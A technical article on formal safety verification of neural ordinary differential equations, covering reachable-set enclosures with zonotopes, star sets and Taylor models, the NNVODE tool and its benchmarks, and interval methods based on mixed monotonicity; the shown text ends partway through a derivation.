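# Direct safety verification of neural ODEs: reachable sets, barrier certificates and their relation to abstraction

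## Neural ODEs and what a safety proof must show

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a differential equation dx/dt = f(x) in which f is a neural network. The vector x describes the state of a system, and f, the vector field, gives the direction and speed of motion at each state. To run the model, one picks an initial state and follows the equation for some time. Developers use neural ODEs to classify images, model physical processes from data and control machines, and in some of these uses a bad state means a collision or a misread signal. Safety verification is the attempt to prove that no permitted initial state leads to such a state. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, describes these models as "barely studied in terms of safety and formal guarantees".

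### The equation and its flow

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) gave the model its present form. It starts from a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input: h(t+1) = h(t) + f(h(t), θ(t)), where θ(t) holds the layer's weights. Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme for differential equations, advances a solution by the same formula. With more layers and smaller steps, the sequence of layers approaches a continuous curve that solves dh/dt = f(h, t, θ). The network's input becomes the initial value h(0), its output becomes h(T), and a numerical solver replaces the stack of layers. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026) also cites a forerunner from 1992. It covers only the autonomous case, in which f depends on the state but not on time, as does most of what follows.

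A proof about all trajectories assumes that each initial state has exactly one trajectory. This is usually guaranteed by requiring f to be Lipschitz, meaning that some constant L satisfies ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, so the difference in velocity between two states is at most L times the distance between them. By a standard theorem, stated in *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009), if f is Lipschitz on a region, then the solution from any point of the region exists and is unique on some maximal time interval. Networks with finite weights and ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations are Lipschitz on the whole space, so their trajectories neither branch nor run off to infinity in finite time.

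The flow φ(t, x) is the state that the system reaches at time t from the initial state x. It satisfies φ(0, x) = x and φ(t, φ(s, x)) = φ(t + s, x). The second identity lets a verifier work in short time steps, starting each step from the result of the previous one.

Many methods also need the Jacobian of f, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. This entry measures how the i-th component of the velocity responds to a small change in the j-th coordinate. On a convex region, any upper bound on the norm of the Jacobian is a Lipschitz constant for f.

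### A small example

The following system is constructed for illustration and comes from no published benchmark:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 0.5 tanh(x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 0.5 tanh(x₁)

The initial set is the box 0.6 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.8, −0.1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.1, and a state is unsafe when x₁ ≥ 0.95. The right-hand side is a network with two tanh neurons and a direct linear connection from input to output, which supplies the terms −x₁ and −x₂. Those terms pull the state towards the origin while the tanh terms turn it clockwise. A numerical solution starting at the centre of the box, (0.7, 0), passes roughly through (0.23, −0.12) at time 1 and (0.05, −0.08) at time 2.

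The Jacobian has −1 in both diagonal entries, 0.5(1 − tanh² x₂) in the upper right and −0.5(1 − tanh² x₁) in the lower left. The absolute values in each row sum to at most 1.5, so L = 1.5 is a Lipschitz constant when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate.

One line of algebra proves this system safe for all time. Wherever x₁ = 0.95, the velocity dx₁/dt is less than −0.95 + 0.5 = −0.45, so x₁ is falling and no trajectory can reach x₁ = 0.95 from the left. Larger networks rarely allow such a short proof, but this example shows how much of a known result each method can recover.

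### What people use neural ODEs for

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the first of these uses, a classifier block, by replacing the six residual blocks of a small residual network for handwritten digits with a single differential equation. The new network had a test error of 0.42 per cent with 0.22 million parameters, against 0.41 per cent with 0.60 million for the original. It still had ordinary layers before and after the equation. In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) call any chain of layers that includes at least one neural ODE a general neural ODE (GNODE).

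A neural ODE can also model a process that unfolds in time. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues modelled spiral-shaped time series with a four-dimensional hidden state. A network with one hidden layer of 20 units determined how that state changed over time. A differential equation suits such data because it can handle observations made at irregular times. *DyNODE* (2020) applies the same idea to continuous control, where the learned equation models the dynamics of the controlled system.

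Finally, the neural ODE may be the controller. Sayed and colleagues list the controllers of safety-critical cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software) among the settings that make verification pressing. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) points out that most work on neural controllers instead considers an ordinary network that issues commands at discrete times, while the plant (the machine being controlled) moves in between. A neural ODE acts continuously. A proof has to cover the controller and plant together, because the state of each affects the motion of the other.

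These uses differ in which part of a trajectory matters. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues observe that when a neural ODE replaces layers, the developer fixes the integration time before training, typically at 1, and only the value at that time passes to the next layer. When it models a process, the user chooses the time span, and the whole trajectory over that span matters.

### Safe at the end, safe throughout, safe for ever

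A safety question has three ingredients: an initial set X₀, an unsafe set U and a horizon T. Abate and colleagues call a trajectory safe if it stays out of U at every time from 0 to T, and the system safe if every trajectory from X₀ is safe. That is one of three questions that the literature asks:

- Safe at the final time: φ(T, x) lies outside U for every x in X₀.
- Safe throughout a finite interval: φ(t, x) lies outside U for every x in X₀ and every t from 0 to T.
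- Safe for ever: φ(t, x) lies outside U for every x in X₀ and every t ≥ 0.

Safety for all time implies safety on every finite interval, which implies safety at the end of that interval. Neither converse holds. Suppose the unsafe states in the example were those with x₂ ≤ −0.11. On the trajectory from (0.7, 0), x₂ falls to about −0.116 near time 1 and rises back to −0.08 by time 2, so a check at time 2 alone would pass the trajectory even though it had been unsafe earlier.

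Proving safety for all time also requires a different kind of argument, because a step-by-step computation can cover only a finite time. The standard approach is to find a forward invariant set, which no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves, that contains X₀ and avoids U. A barrier certificate is a function that defines such a set, and *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) relies on this property. In the example, the half-plane x₁ < 0.95 is such a set.

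Adversarial robustness, the best-known safety property of classifiers, concerns only a neural ODE's state at the final time, which training has fixed. An image classifier is robust at a given picture if no small alteration of the picture changes the label. If "small" means that no pixel value moves by more than ε, the altered pictures form a box around the original, and this box is the initial set X₀. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that certifying robustness then means determining whether any point of the box lands in the region of wrong decisions. For a neural ODE whose final state lists one score per label, Sayed and colleagues count a state as safe if the correct label y scores at least as high as every other label j, that is, if x_y ≥ x_j for all j ≠ y.

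A trajectory may pass through a region where a rival label leads at time 0.5. This is harmless because the label is read only at the end. In a GNODE, the box first passes through the layers before the differential equation, and the scores are compared after the last layer, but the question still concerns only the output.

### Reachable sets and enclosures

The reachable set at time t, written R(t), is the set of states φ(t, x) for all x in X₀. The reachtube over an interval is the union of the reachable sets at all times in it. The system is safe at time T exactly when R(T) does not intersect U, and safe throughout the interval exactly when the reachtube does not intersect U.

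Some authors use the word reachtube more loosely. *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a sequence of sets at listed times. Even if every set in the sequence avoids the unsafe region, the system could enter that region between listed times. A proof for the whole interval therefore needs the union of the reachable sets over all times in the interval, or a bound on how far the system can move between listed times.

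Verifiers generally cannot compute R(t) exactly for a nonlinear neural ODE, so they compute an enclosure, a set with a manageable shape that contains R(t) and is usually larger. If the enclosure does not intersect U, neither does R(t), and the proof is complete. If the enclosure overlaps U, the overlap may contain reachable states or only unreachable states that the method added.

The second case arises easily, as the example shows. Two trajectories of a system with Lipschitz constant L that start a distance d apart are at most d·e^(Lt) apart at time t. Every point of the initial box lies within 0.1 of its centre, so with L = 1.5 every reachable state lies within 0.1·e^(1.5t) of the centre's trajectory. At time 1 this radius is about 0.45, which gives x₁ ≤ 0.23 + 0.45 = 0.68, so the system is safe at that time if the numerical solution for the centre is accurate. At time 2 the radius is about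 2.01, the bound on x₁ is 2.06, and the enclosure reaches far into the unsafe region.

The system is no more dangerous at time 2 than at time 1. The −1 entries on the diagonal of the Jacobian draw trajectories together, but the estimate with constant 1.5 counts them as if they drove trajectories apart. An estimate that keeps the sign has −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 in the exponent instead of 1.5. It puts every reachable state at time 2 within 0.04 of the centre's trajectory, a radius about fifty times smaller than the first estimate gives.

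*Lagrangian Reachtubes* (2020) states that coarse enclosures lead in practice to a prohibitive number of false positives, in which the reachtube intersects the unsafe set but no trajectory enters it. A careful verifier therefore needs more than two verdicts. TNODEV, a tool from Sayed and colleagues, returns SAFE when it has a proof, FALSIFIED when it has found an unsafe trajectory, and UNKNOWN when its budget runs out before it has either.

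### Why simulation is not a proof

One way to test a system is to simulate it from many starting points. Abate and colleagues call simulations useful but insufficient, for two reasons. Each simulation covers only one of the infinitely many initial states in a box. The solver also only approximates the trajectory, and does so at finitely many times, so a brief excursion into the unsafe set can go undetected between two steps.

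How much a simulation can miss depends on what else we know about the system. If the vector field is arbitrary, even a thousand safe runs don't prove that a run from another starting point is safe. With a Lipschitz constant and a bound on the solver's error, a single run can bound all the trajectories that start near it, as in the calculation at time 1, but the simulation is then part of an enclosure method.

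One trajectory is enough to show that a system is unsafe, provided that it enters the unsafe set by more than the numerical error. TNODEV therefore first simulates trajectories from the corners and centre of the initial box and from random points. It starts the slower computation of enclosures only if none of these trajectories enters the unsafe set.

### Soundness and completeness

A verification method is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if it always ends with a correct verdict, safe or unsafe. Soundness alone does not make a method useful, because a method that always answers "unknown" is sound.

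Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define soundness and completeness for the computed set instead of the verdict. A computed set is sound if it contains every output that the network can produce from the input set. It is complete if it contains those outputs and no others, which makes it the exact reachable set. Their method is sound but incomplete. A sound enclosure yields sound verdicts, and an exact reachable set would settle the final-time question either way.

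No method can decide safety over unlimited time for all differential equations. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* collects constructions in which a smooth, low-dimensional equation simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, step by step. Deciding whether a trajectory of such an equation ever enters a given region would require deciding whether the machine ever halts, which no algorithm can do for all machines. This result does not automatically carry over to neural ODEs, because these equations are not neural networks, and a network that approximates one of them need not behave the same way over unlimited time.

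Two results come closer to neural ODEs. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for a ReLU network in a feedback loop, even with a trivial plant and a single initial state. Bournez and colleagues study five-dimensional neural ODEs that a numerical scheme has discretized into steps. Reachability is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited. If the number is limited to T, and T is written in unary (as a row of T marks), the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If T is written in binary, the problem becomes exponentially harder.

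Bournez and colleagues read this as a warning to anyone who verifies a low-dimensional neural ODE. That goes somewhat beyond the theorem, because their vector field changes with time and their numerical scheme takes steps of length 1, which is large enough for the discrete sequence and the true solution to differ widely. They acknowledge this and leave the exact continuous flow as an open problem.

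A weaker form of completeness is available over a bounded time horizon. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, consider procedures that take a formula and a tolerance δ > 0 and return one of two answers: the formula has no solution, or a version of it with numerical perturbations of at most δ has one. If the formula is "some trajectory from X₀ enters U before time T", the first answer proves safety. The second means that the system is unsafe or within δ of being so, and does not distinguish between these cases. Gao and colleagues prove that such procedures exist for bounded problems that involve solutions of Lipschitz differential equations, and *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) extends the approach to systems that switch between several equations. If a system remains safe under perturbations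 of up to δ, such a procedure will eventually prove it safe, so the obstacle at a finite horizon is mostly computation time.

### Direct methods and abstraction

The distinction between direct methods and abstraction goes back to Abate and colleagues, who studied nonlinear systems that need not be neural. They replace such a system with a neural ODE plus a bounded disturbance, chosen so that the replacement includes every trajectory of the original. A safety proof for the replacement therefore also holds for the original. They then needed a way to verify the neural ODE, and mentioned three recent works as direct methods: Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR) and its successor GoTube, which compute reachtubes with statistical guarantees, and NNVODE, the tool of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, which computes deterministic enclosures. None of the three allowed for a disturbance, so Abate and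 colleagues translated the neural ODE into a hybrid automaton, a finite set of modes with a simple differential equation in each. Their follow-up, *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023), reports the same gap and again builds equivalent models "rather than handling the neural network directly".

The literature does not use the word "abstraction" consistently. Gruenbacher and colleagues, who developed SLR, call it an "abstraction-based technique", and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues repeat the label. SLR abstracts the reachable set by enclosing its irregular shape in an ellipsoid, but leaves the differential equation unchanged. In that sense every enclosure is an abstraction, so the term no longer distinguishes one method from another. Sayed and colleagues instead contrast direct reachability analysis with an indirect route that bounds the difference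 between a neural ODE and a residual network and then transfers a proof from one to the other.

Here, a method is direct if it analyses the neural ODE's own equation without substituting another model for the whole analysis. SLR is direct, and so is a method that approximates f by a linear function within one short time step, adds a bound on the error, and returns to f for the next step. A barrier certificate is also direct because its conditions refer to f itself. Translating the neural ODE into a hybrid automaton is not direct, and neither is transferring a proof from a residual network.

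## Enclosing reachable sets with zonotopes and star sets

The Lipschitz estimate for the small example failed at time 2 because it reduced the Jacobian to a single number. Set propagation keeps the whole matrix. It moves the initial set forward a short time with a linear approximation of f, enlarges the result enough to cover the approximation error, and repeats from the new set. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) describes the technique as an extension of numerical integration from numbers to sets.

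### One step of the computation

Divide the interval from 0 to T into steps of length τ, and let S be a set that encloses the reachable set at the start of a step. Choose a point c near the middle of S and write

f(x) = f(c) + A(x − c) + r(x),

where A is the Jacobian at c and r(x) is whatever the linear part misses. If f has continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives each component of r the form

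rᵢ(x) = ½ (x − c)ᵀ Hᵢ(ξ) (x − c),

where Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of fᵢ and ξ is some point between c and x. This expression is the Lagrange remainder. The verifier does not know ξ, but it can bound Hᵢ over a whole region with interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. The outcome is a small box E that contains r(x) for every x in the region.

As long as a trajectory stays in that region, it satisfies dx/dt = f(c) + A(x − c) + e(t) for some error e(t) in E. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*, treat the error in this way, as an uncertain input to a linear system, so that the linear system's reachable set encloses the original one. A linear equation has an explicit solution:

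x(τ) = c + e^(Aτ)(x(0) − c) + ∫₀^τ e^(As) f(c) ds + ∫₀^τ e^(A(τ−s)) e(s) ds.

The matrix exponential e^(Aτ) turns and stretches the set exactly, apart from rounding. The first integral shifts the whole set by a fixed vector. The second integral depends on the unknown error, so the verifier encloses all the integral's possible values in a small set and adds that set to the result. The verifier then picks a new centre, computes a new Jacobian and takes the next step.

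### Where the error bound has to hold

In the example, the centre of the initial box is (0.7, 0), and the Jacobian there has rows (−1, 0.5) and (−0.317, −1). Only the tanh terms contribute to the remainder. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, and x₁ lies within 0.1 of the centre, so the remainder in the second component is at most 0.5 · ½ · 0.77 · 0.1², or about 0.0019. The same calculation gives a bound of 0.0005 for the first component, because tanh is almost linear near zero. An allowance of 0.002 per component therefore covers the initial box.

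The bound of 0.002 does not cover the whole step, because the trajectories leave the box at once. With τ = 0.1, the left edge of the set has moved to about x₁ = 0.538 by the end of the step, where the second remainder is about 0.005. An enclosure that allowed for only 0.002 could therefore miss reachable states. The linear equation with error e(t) has to describe the trajectories at every moment of the step, so E has to cover the remainder over the step's whole reachtube.

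The verifier needs the reachtube to bound the error and the error bound to compute the reachtube, so it starts by guessing a box B that contains the tube. It bounds the remainder over B and uses that bound to compute the tube. If the tube stays strictly inside B, the bound is valid, because every trajectory obeys it while in B and therefore cannot reach B's boundary. Otherwise, the verifier enlarges B or shortens the step. In the example, the box 0.53 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.81, −0.13 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.11 passes this test, with remainders of at most 0.0011 and 0.0056. Over 0.1 time units, they widen the set by at most about 0.0001 on each side in x₁ and 0.0005 in x₂.

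The remainder grows with the square of the distance from c, so halving the width of a set cuts the remainder to about a quarter. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss therefore split a set when the error gets too large. But each split adds another set to propagate, and in high dimensions the number of sets grows quickly. Althoff and colleagues point out in their survey that, without splitting, linearisation works poorly for systems whose reachable sets do not contract enough. The example is a favourable case because of the −1 entries on its diagonal.

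### Zonotopes

The method needs a shape on which these operations are cheap. A zonotope is a set of the form

Z = { c + α₁g₁ + … + α_p g_p : −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 },

with a centre c and generator vectors g₁, …, g_p. The initial box of the example is the zonotope with centre (0.7, 0) and generators (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1).

Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix M gives exactly the zonotope with centre Mc and generators Mgᵢ. The Minkowski sum of two sets consists of all sums of a point from one and a point from the other, and for zonotopes it can be computed exactly by adding the centres and joining the two lists of generators. These two operations move a set through one step and add the error. They are harder to compute for many other shapes. According to Althoff and colleagues, the Minkowski sum of two polytopes stored as lists of faces can take computation that grows exponentially with the dimension.

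Intersections, unions and convex hulls of zonotopes are generally not zonotopes, so a verifier has to enclose them in a zonotope. To check safety throughout a time step, verifiers commonly take the convex hull of the reachable sets at the start and end of the step and enlarge it slightly to allow for curved trajectories.

In the example, one step of length 0.1 moves the centre to about (0.633, −0.028) and turns the generators into (0.090, −0.003) and (0.005, 0.090). A zonotope's half-width along a coordinate is the sum of the absolute values of its generators' entries, here about 0.095 in x₁ and 0.093 in x₂. With the error included, x₁ lies between 0.537 and 0.728 at time 0.1. The guessed box B bounds x₁ below 0.81 throughout the step, so no trajectory reaches 0.95.

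After twenty such steps, at time 2, the enclosure extends about 0.02 on either side of its centre in each coordinate. The Lipschitz estimate gave 2.01, and the estimate that kept the sign of the diagonal entries gave 0.04.

### The wrapping effect

Each step of the example adds two short generators for the error, so there are 42 generators by time 2. For a fixed dimension, the number of generators grows linearly with the number of steps, and the total work grows quadratically. Tools therefore occasionally replace a zonotope with one that contains it but has fewer generators. The replacement also contains states that the system cannot reach. Later steps propagate these states and enlarge the set again, and the resulting growth is called the wrapping effect.

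Repeated enclosure can greatly enlarge a set even under a pure rotation. Turning a square by 45 degrees and enclosing it in an upright square increases the side by a factor of √2. After eight such turns, the original square is back where it started, but the enclosure is 16 times as wide. Shorter steps don't fix this, because they require more enclosures. Althoff and colleagues note that for linear systems the error of the plain recurrence shrinks in proportion to τ, but that this guarantee is lost once each step includes a reduction.

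The overestimate is smaller in the example because the flow contracts as it rotates. If a verifier replaced the set with an upright box after each of the twenty steps, the box at time 2 would extend about 0.034 either side of the centre in x₁, instead of 0.02. The signed estimate gives a similar figure, 0.04, because it measures distance by the largest difference in any coordinate and so also uses boxes.

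### Linear and nonlinear blocks

If every layer of f is linear, then f(x) = Ax + b, the remainder is zero, and the Jacobian is constant. The flow at time T is a single affine map, x ↦ e^(AT)x + d, where d is a fixed vector. The reachable set at time T is the image of the initial set under that map, and a zonotope represents it exactly. Computing it requires no error bounds or splitting, and no intermediate steps if only the final time matters.

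Solutions of a linear equation can also be added together. A tool can simulate one trajectory from the centre of the initial set and, for each generator, another from the centre displaced by that generator. Combining these runs with the coefficients αᵢ gives the trajectory from any other initial state. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, a 2024 paper, mentions such simulation-based methods, calls the linear case well studied and reports that specialised techniques handle systems with thousands of state variables. Althoff and colleagues describe a way to avoid wrapping even when a linear system has a changing disturbance. They reorder the computation to propagate the initial set and the disturbance separately, which avoids the extra growth of the enclosure while keeping the amount of computation linear in the number of steps.

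None of this applies when f is a network with tanh or sigmoid neurons. The sum of two trajectories is generally not a trajectory, the Jacobian varies with the state, and the flow can bend a box of initial states into a curved set that no zonotope fits closely.

### Taylor models

Higher-order methods follow the bend. A Taylor model describes the state at time t as a polynomial in t and the initial state, plus an interval that covers the error:

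x(t) ∈ P(t, x₀) + I.

To find I, a tool guesses an interval and substitutes the model into the integral form of the equation, x(t) = x₀ + ∫₀^t f(x(s)) ds. If the resulting interval lies inside the guess, the guess is valid; otherwise the tool tries a larger one. This is the same guess-and-check argument as for B.

The drawback of Taylor models is their number of terms. A polynomial of degree 8 in time and four state variables can have 1,287 coefficients for each component. Flow* and JuliaReach, two general tools for differential equations, use Taylor models. CORA, a library built mainly on zonotopes, instead offers polynomial zonotopes, in which products and powers of the coefficients αᵢ multiply the generators. Althoff and colleagues consider Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes equally expressive.

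### Star sets and ordinary layers

The ordinary layers of a general neural ODE (GNODE) often contain ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so it folds a set along a plane. To follow the fold exactly, a tool has to intersect the set with a half-space, which zonotopes do not allow. A star set does. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, write it as

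Θ = { c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m : Pα ≤ q },

with a centre c, basis vectors vᵢ and a system of linear inequalities on the coefficients. A zonotope is the special case in which the inequalities say only that −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1. (The survey uses a broader definition that permits any condition on α, at the cost of having no general formulas for several operations.)

Linear maps and Minkowski sums are exact on star sets, as they are on zonotopes. Intersection with a half-space aᵀx ≤ b is also exact, because substituting the formula for x turns the condition into one more row of the system Pα ≤ q. Finding a star's extent along a coordinate takes more work than for a zonotope, since it requires solving a linear program instead of summing absolute values.

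If the input of a ReLU neuron can be positive or negative, the exact method splits the star in two, sets the neuron's value to zero on the negative piece and leaves it unchanged on the other. With k such neurons, the star can split into up to 2^k pieces. The approximate method keeps one star. For an input z between l < 0 and u > 0, it introduces a new variable y for the output, with the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These constraints describe the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU over that range. Star-set methods handle curved activations such as tanh only approximately.

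### How NNVODE combines the two

*NNV* (2020), a MATLAB tool for neural networks and the systems they control, used star sets for ordinary networks and CORA's zonotopes for nonlinear plants. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues extended it to neural ODEs as NNVODE, which they claimed was the first deterministic verification framework for networks that mix ordinary and continuous layers.

The algorithm passes a set through the layers of a GNODE in order:

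- In an ordinary layer it uses star sets. The exact method is available for linear, ReLU, convolutional, batch-normalisation and pooling layers, and only the approximate one for tanh, sigmoid, leaky ReLU and saturating linear neurons.
- In a linear ODE block it also uses star sets, with the simulation-based method described above.
- In a nonlinear ODE block it calls CORA and uses zonotopes or polynomial zonotopes, with step settings that the user fixes or that CORA adapts by itself.

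The algorithm returns either the set at the final time or the whole reachtube, depending on how the block is used. It can also handle a control loop if the controller and plant are copied once for each control step, which turns the loop into a long chain of layers. The vector field of an ODE block must have smooth activations, so ReLU can't be used inside a nonlinear block but can be used in the layers around it.

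The tool represents sets as stars in ordinary layers and as zonotopes in nonlinear ODE blocks, so it has to convert between them. Converting a zonotope to a star loses nothing, because every zonotope is a star, but the reverse conversion is lossy, since a star with additional constraints is usually not a zonotope. One sound option is to find the range of each αᵢ by linear programming and drop all the other constraints, which discards the relations between the αᵢ that the ReLU layers had established. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention the conversion as a step between layers but do not explain how they perform it, so the loss is hard to judge. A network whose ODE blocks are all linear avoids this loss, because the set remains a star from input to output.

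### Benchmarks on dynamical systems and control

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues ran all their experiments on a desktop computer, with a limit of two hours for each reachable set. They first compared CORA's four methods on a damped oscillator with ordinary layers around the ODE block. With two states in the block, zonotopes with fixed settings took 34 seconds, with three states 146, and with four 441. The adaptive zonotopes and both kinds of polynomial zonotope needed 202 to 654 seconds for two states and 1,574 to 4,205 for three, and all of them timed out at four. Adaptive polynomial zonotopes produced the smallest sets, but by a margin visible only under magnification. The authors therefore used fixed-step zonotopes for the other nonlinear blocks. (Their list of architectures shows only linear layers in the oscillator's ODE block, so the test may say less about nonlinear equations than its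 heading suggests.)

They then compared NNVODE with three other tools on models consisting only of a differential equation. The times below are in seconds, and a dash means the tool produced no result. GoTube's sets have only a statistical guarantee, so its column isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Time horizon | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 | 3.7 | – | 7.2 | 7.4 |
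| Nonlinear spiral | 10 | – | 106.7 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 0.5 | – | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Fixed-point attractor | 10 | – | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 0.1 | – | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cartpole | 2 | – | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

The spirals have two states, and the rows above use an initial uncertainty of 0.05. The cartpole, a cart that balances a pole, started from a much smaller uncertainty of 0.0001. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call JuliaReach the fastest tool in all cases, but in their own figures Flow* was faster on the linear spiral, and NNVODE was nearly four times as fast on the attractor over the longest horizon. On the cartpole, JuliaReach was more than twenty times faster than NNVODE, and it computed tighter sets on everything except the linear spiral. They tried only three to five parameter settings per tool and say that they are not experts in all of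 them, so a skilled user might have got Flow* to finish where it timed out.

The control benchmark is an adaptive cruise controller, an ordinary neural network that keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues verified it with the original equations of the two cars and with two neural ODEs trained on simulation data to replace them. The tool proved all three versions safe. Verification took 14.9 seconds with the original equations, 0.86 with the linear neural ODE and 998.7 with the nonlinear one, even though the nonlinear network had just one hidden layer of ten tanh neurons. However, the linear model produced the largest reachable set of the three.

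The last series of experiments used random GNODEs of six sizes, each with two nonlinear ODE blocks, from two states per block in the smallest to five in the largest. At an input uncertainty of 0.01, computation time rose from 57 seconds for the smallest to 224 for the largest, although the second-smallest took only 16. At 0.04, one of the five-state models took 1,226 seconds and the other 244. The paper attributes most of the growth to the number of states in the ODE blocks, and much less to the number of inputs and outputs. These runs measured only time, so they don't show whether the enclosures were tight enough to prove anything.

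### The image classifiers

The largest networks in the study classify the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Three have fully connected layers and three have convolutional layers, and each contains one ODE block. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested 50 random images under each of six perturbations: changes of up to 0.5, 1 or 2 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, and changes of up to 2.55, 12.75 or 25.5 in 80 of the pixels. (Their text gives 0.05 for the smallest change, but the table of results has 0.5.)

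For the fully connected networks, NNVODE proved at least 96 per cent of the images robust in every test, taking about half a second or less per image. For the smallest convolutional network, the proportion fell to 86 per cent when every pixel could change by 2, and to 78 per cent under the strongest change to 80 pixels. For the largest, NNVODE proved every image robust in every test, but took an average of 1,064 to 1,736 seconds per image when all pixels could change. Because the method is incomplete, these percentages are lower limits on the proportion of images that are robust.

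The ODE block of the largest network has 2,704 states, compared with five in the random models, but the ODE blocks in all six classifiers are linear. Over a fixed integration time, such a block computes one affine map, just as a fully connected layer without an activation does. The map is even simpler in the three convolutional networks, because the vector field passes through a layer of only ten neurons and its matrix A therefore has rank at most ten. The results show that star sets can carry an image-sized set through a network that contains a linear differential equation. They are not evidence that CORA's zonotopes could do the same for a nonlinear block of that size, and the results for the damped oscillator and the cartpole suggest that they could not.

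Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that scaling nonlinear reachability analysis is a main difficulty. They propose improving how the tool chooses the regions over which it linearises, and using Koopman linearisation, which looks for new coordinates in which the system behaves almost linearly. Koopman linearisation would need a bound on its approximation error for its verdicts to be sound.

### NNV 2.0, NNV3 and ModelVerification.jl

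NNVODE later became part of NNV 2.0. Sayed and colleagues, who compared NNV 2.0 and CORA with their own TNODEV in 2026, call NNV 2.0 the closest existing tool to a full verifier because it also checks the safety property. However, it computes reachability only once per query and does not split the initial set when the result is inconclusive. CORA can also analyze a neural ODE directly, as it would any other nonlinear equation, but it returns only an enclosure, and the user must check the safety property.

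The current version, NNV3, still lists neural ODEs among the models it supports, as does the NNV team's entry in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Tumlin and colleagues add support for graph networks, video classifiers, perturbed weights and fairness properties, but none of their experiments involves a neural ODE. They also add a mode that estimates the reachable set from samples. This estimate may leave out some outputs, so a "safe" verdict based on it holds only with a stated probability and can't replace the sound analysis.

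Few tools are available outside this family. *ModelVerification.jl* (Wei, Marzari and colleagues, 2024) presents a Julia toolbox that lists neural ODEs alongside feed-forward, convolutional and residual networks. Its code example checks a neural ODE over one unit of time with a Taylor-based method, using a two-dimensional box as the input set and a rectangle as the safe set. The example also specifies a search of up to ten iterations and a rule for bisecting the input set, but Sayed and colleagues classify the toolbox as having no such refinement for neural ODEs. The published experiments do not resolve this discrepancy, because Wei and colleagues report times for residual networks and a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks but no results for a neural ODE.

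## Interval bounds, input splitting and boundary analysis

Interval methods enclose the reachable set in an axis-aligned box. The box needs only two numbers per coordinate, so it takes less memory to store and less computation to propagate than other enclosures. But the wrapping effect loosens its bounds the most, because a box cannot rotate with the flow. A verifier can recover some of the lost precision by splitting the initial box into smaller ones or by propagating only its boundary.

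### Moving the faces of a box

Let l(t) and u(t) be the lower and upper corners of a box at time t. For each coordinate i, the box has a lower face, where xᵢ = lᵢ, and an upper face, where xᵢ = uᵢ. No trajectory can escape through a lower face that never rises faster than the states on it. The tightest rule of this kind moves the face at the lowest velocity found anywhere on it,

dlᵢ/dt = min { fᵢ(y) : l ≤ y ≤ u, yᵢ = lᵢ },

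and moves the upper face at the highest velocity found there. Coogan, in *Mixed Monotonicity for Reachability and Safety in Dynamical Systems*, explains that this rule works for any Lipschitz vector field but is seldom practical. The minimum often has no closed formula, and where one exists, it can have exponentially many cases.

Tools therefore use a simpler formula that is at least as cautious. A decomposition function g(x, x̂) takes two states and satisfies three conditions:

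- g(x, x) = f(x).
- gᵢ never decreases when a coordinate of x other than xᵢ increases.
- gᵢ never increases when any coordinate of x̂ increases.

Coogan calls a system mixed monotone with respect to g if g meets these conditions. The two corners then follow

dl/dt = g(l, u), du/dt = g(u, l),

starting from the corners of the initial box. This embedding system has 2n unknowns if the original has n, and a single solution of it gives a box for every time up to the horizon.

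To see why the box contains every trajectory, suppose that a trajectory x(t) inside it touches the lower face xᵢ = lᵢ. Then

dxᵢ/dt = gᵢ(x, x) ≥ gᵢ(l, x) ≥ gᵢ(l, u) = dlᵢ/dt.

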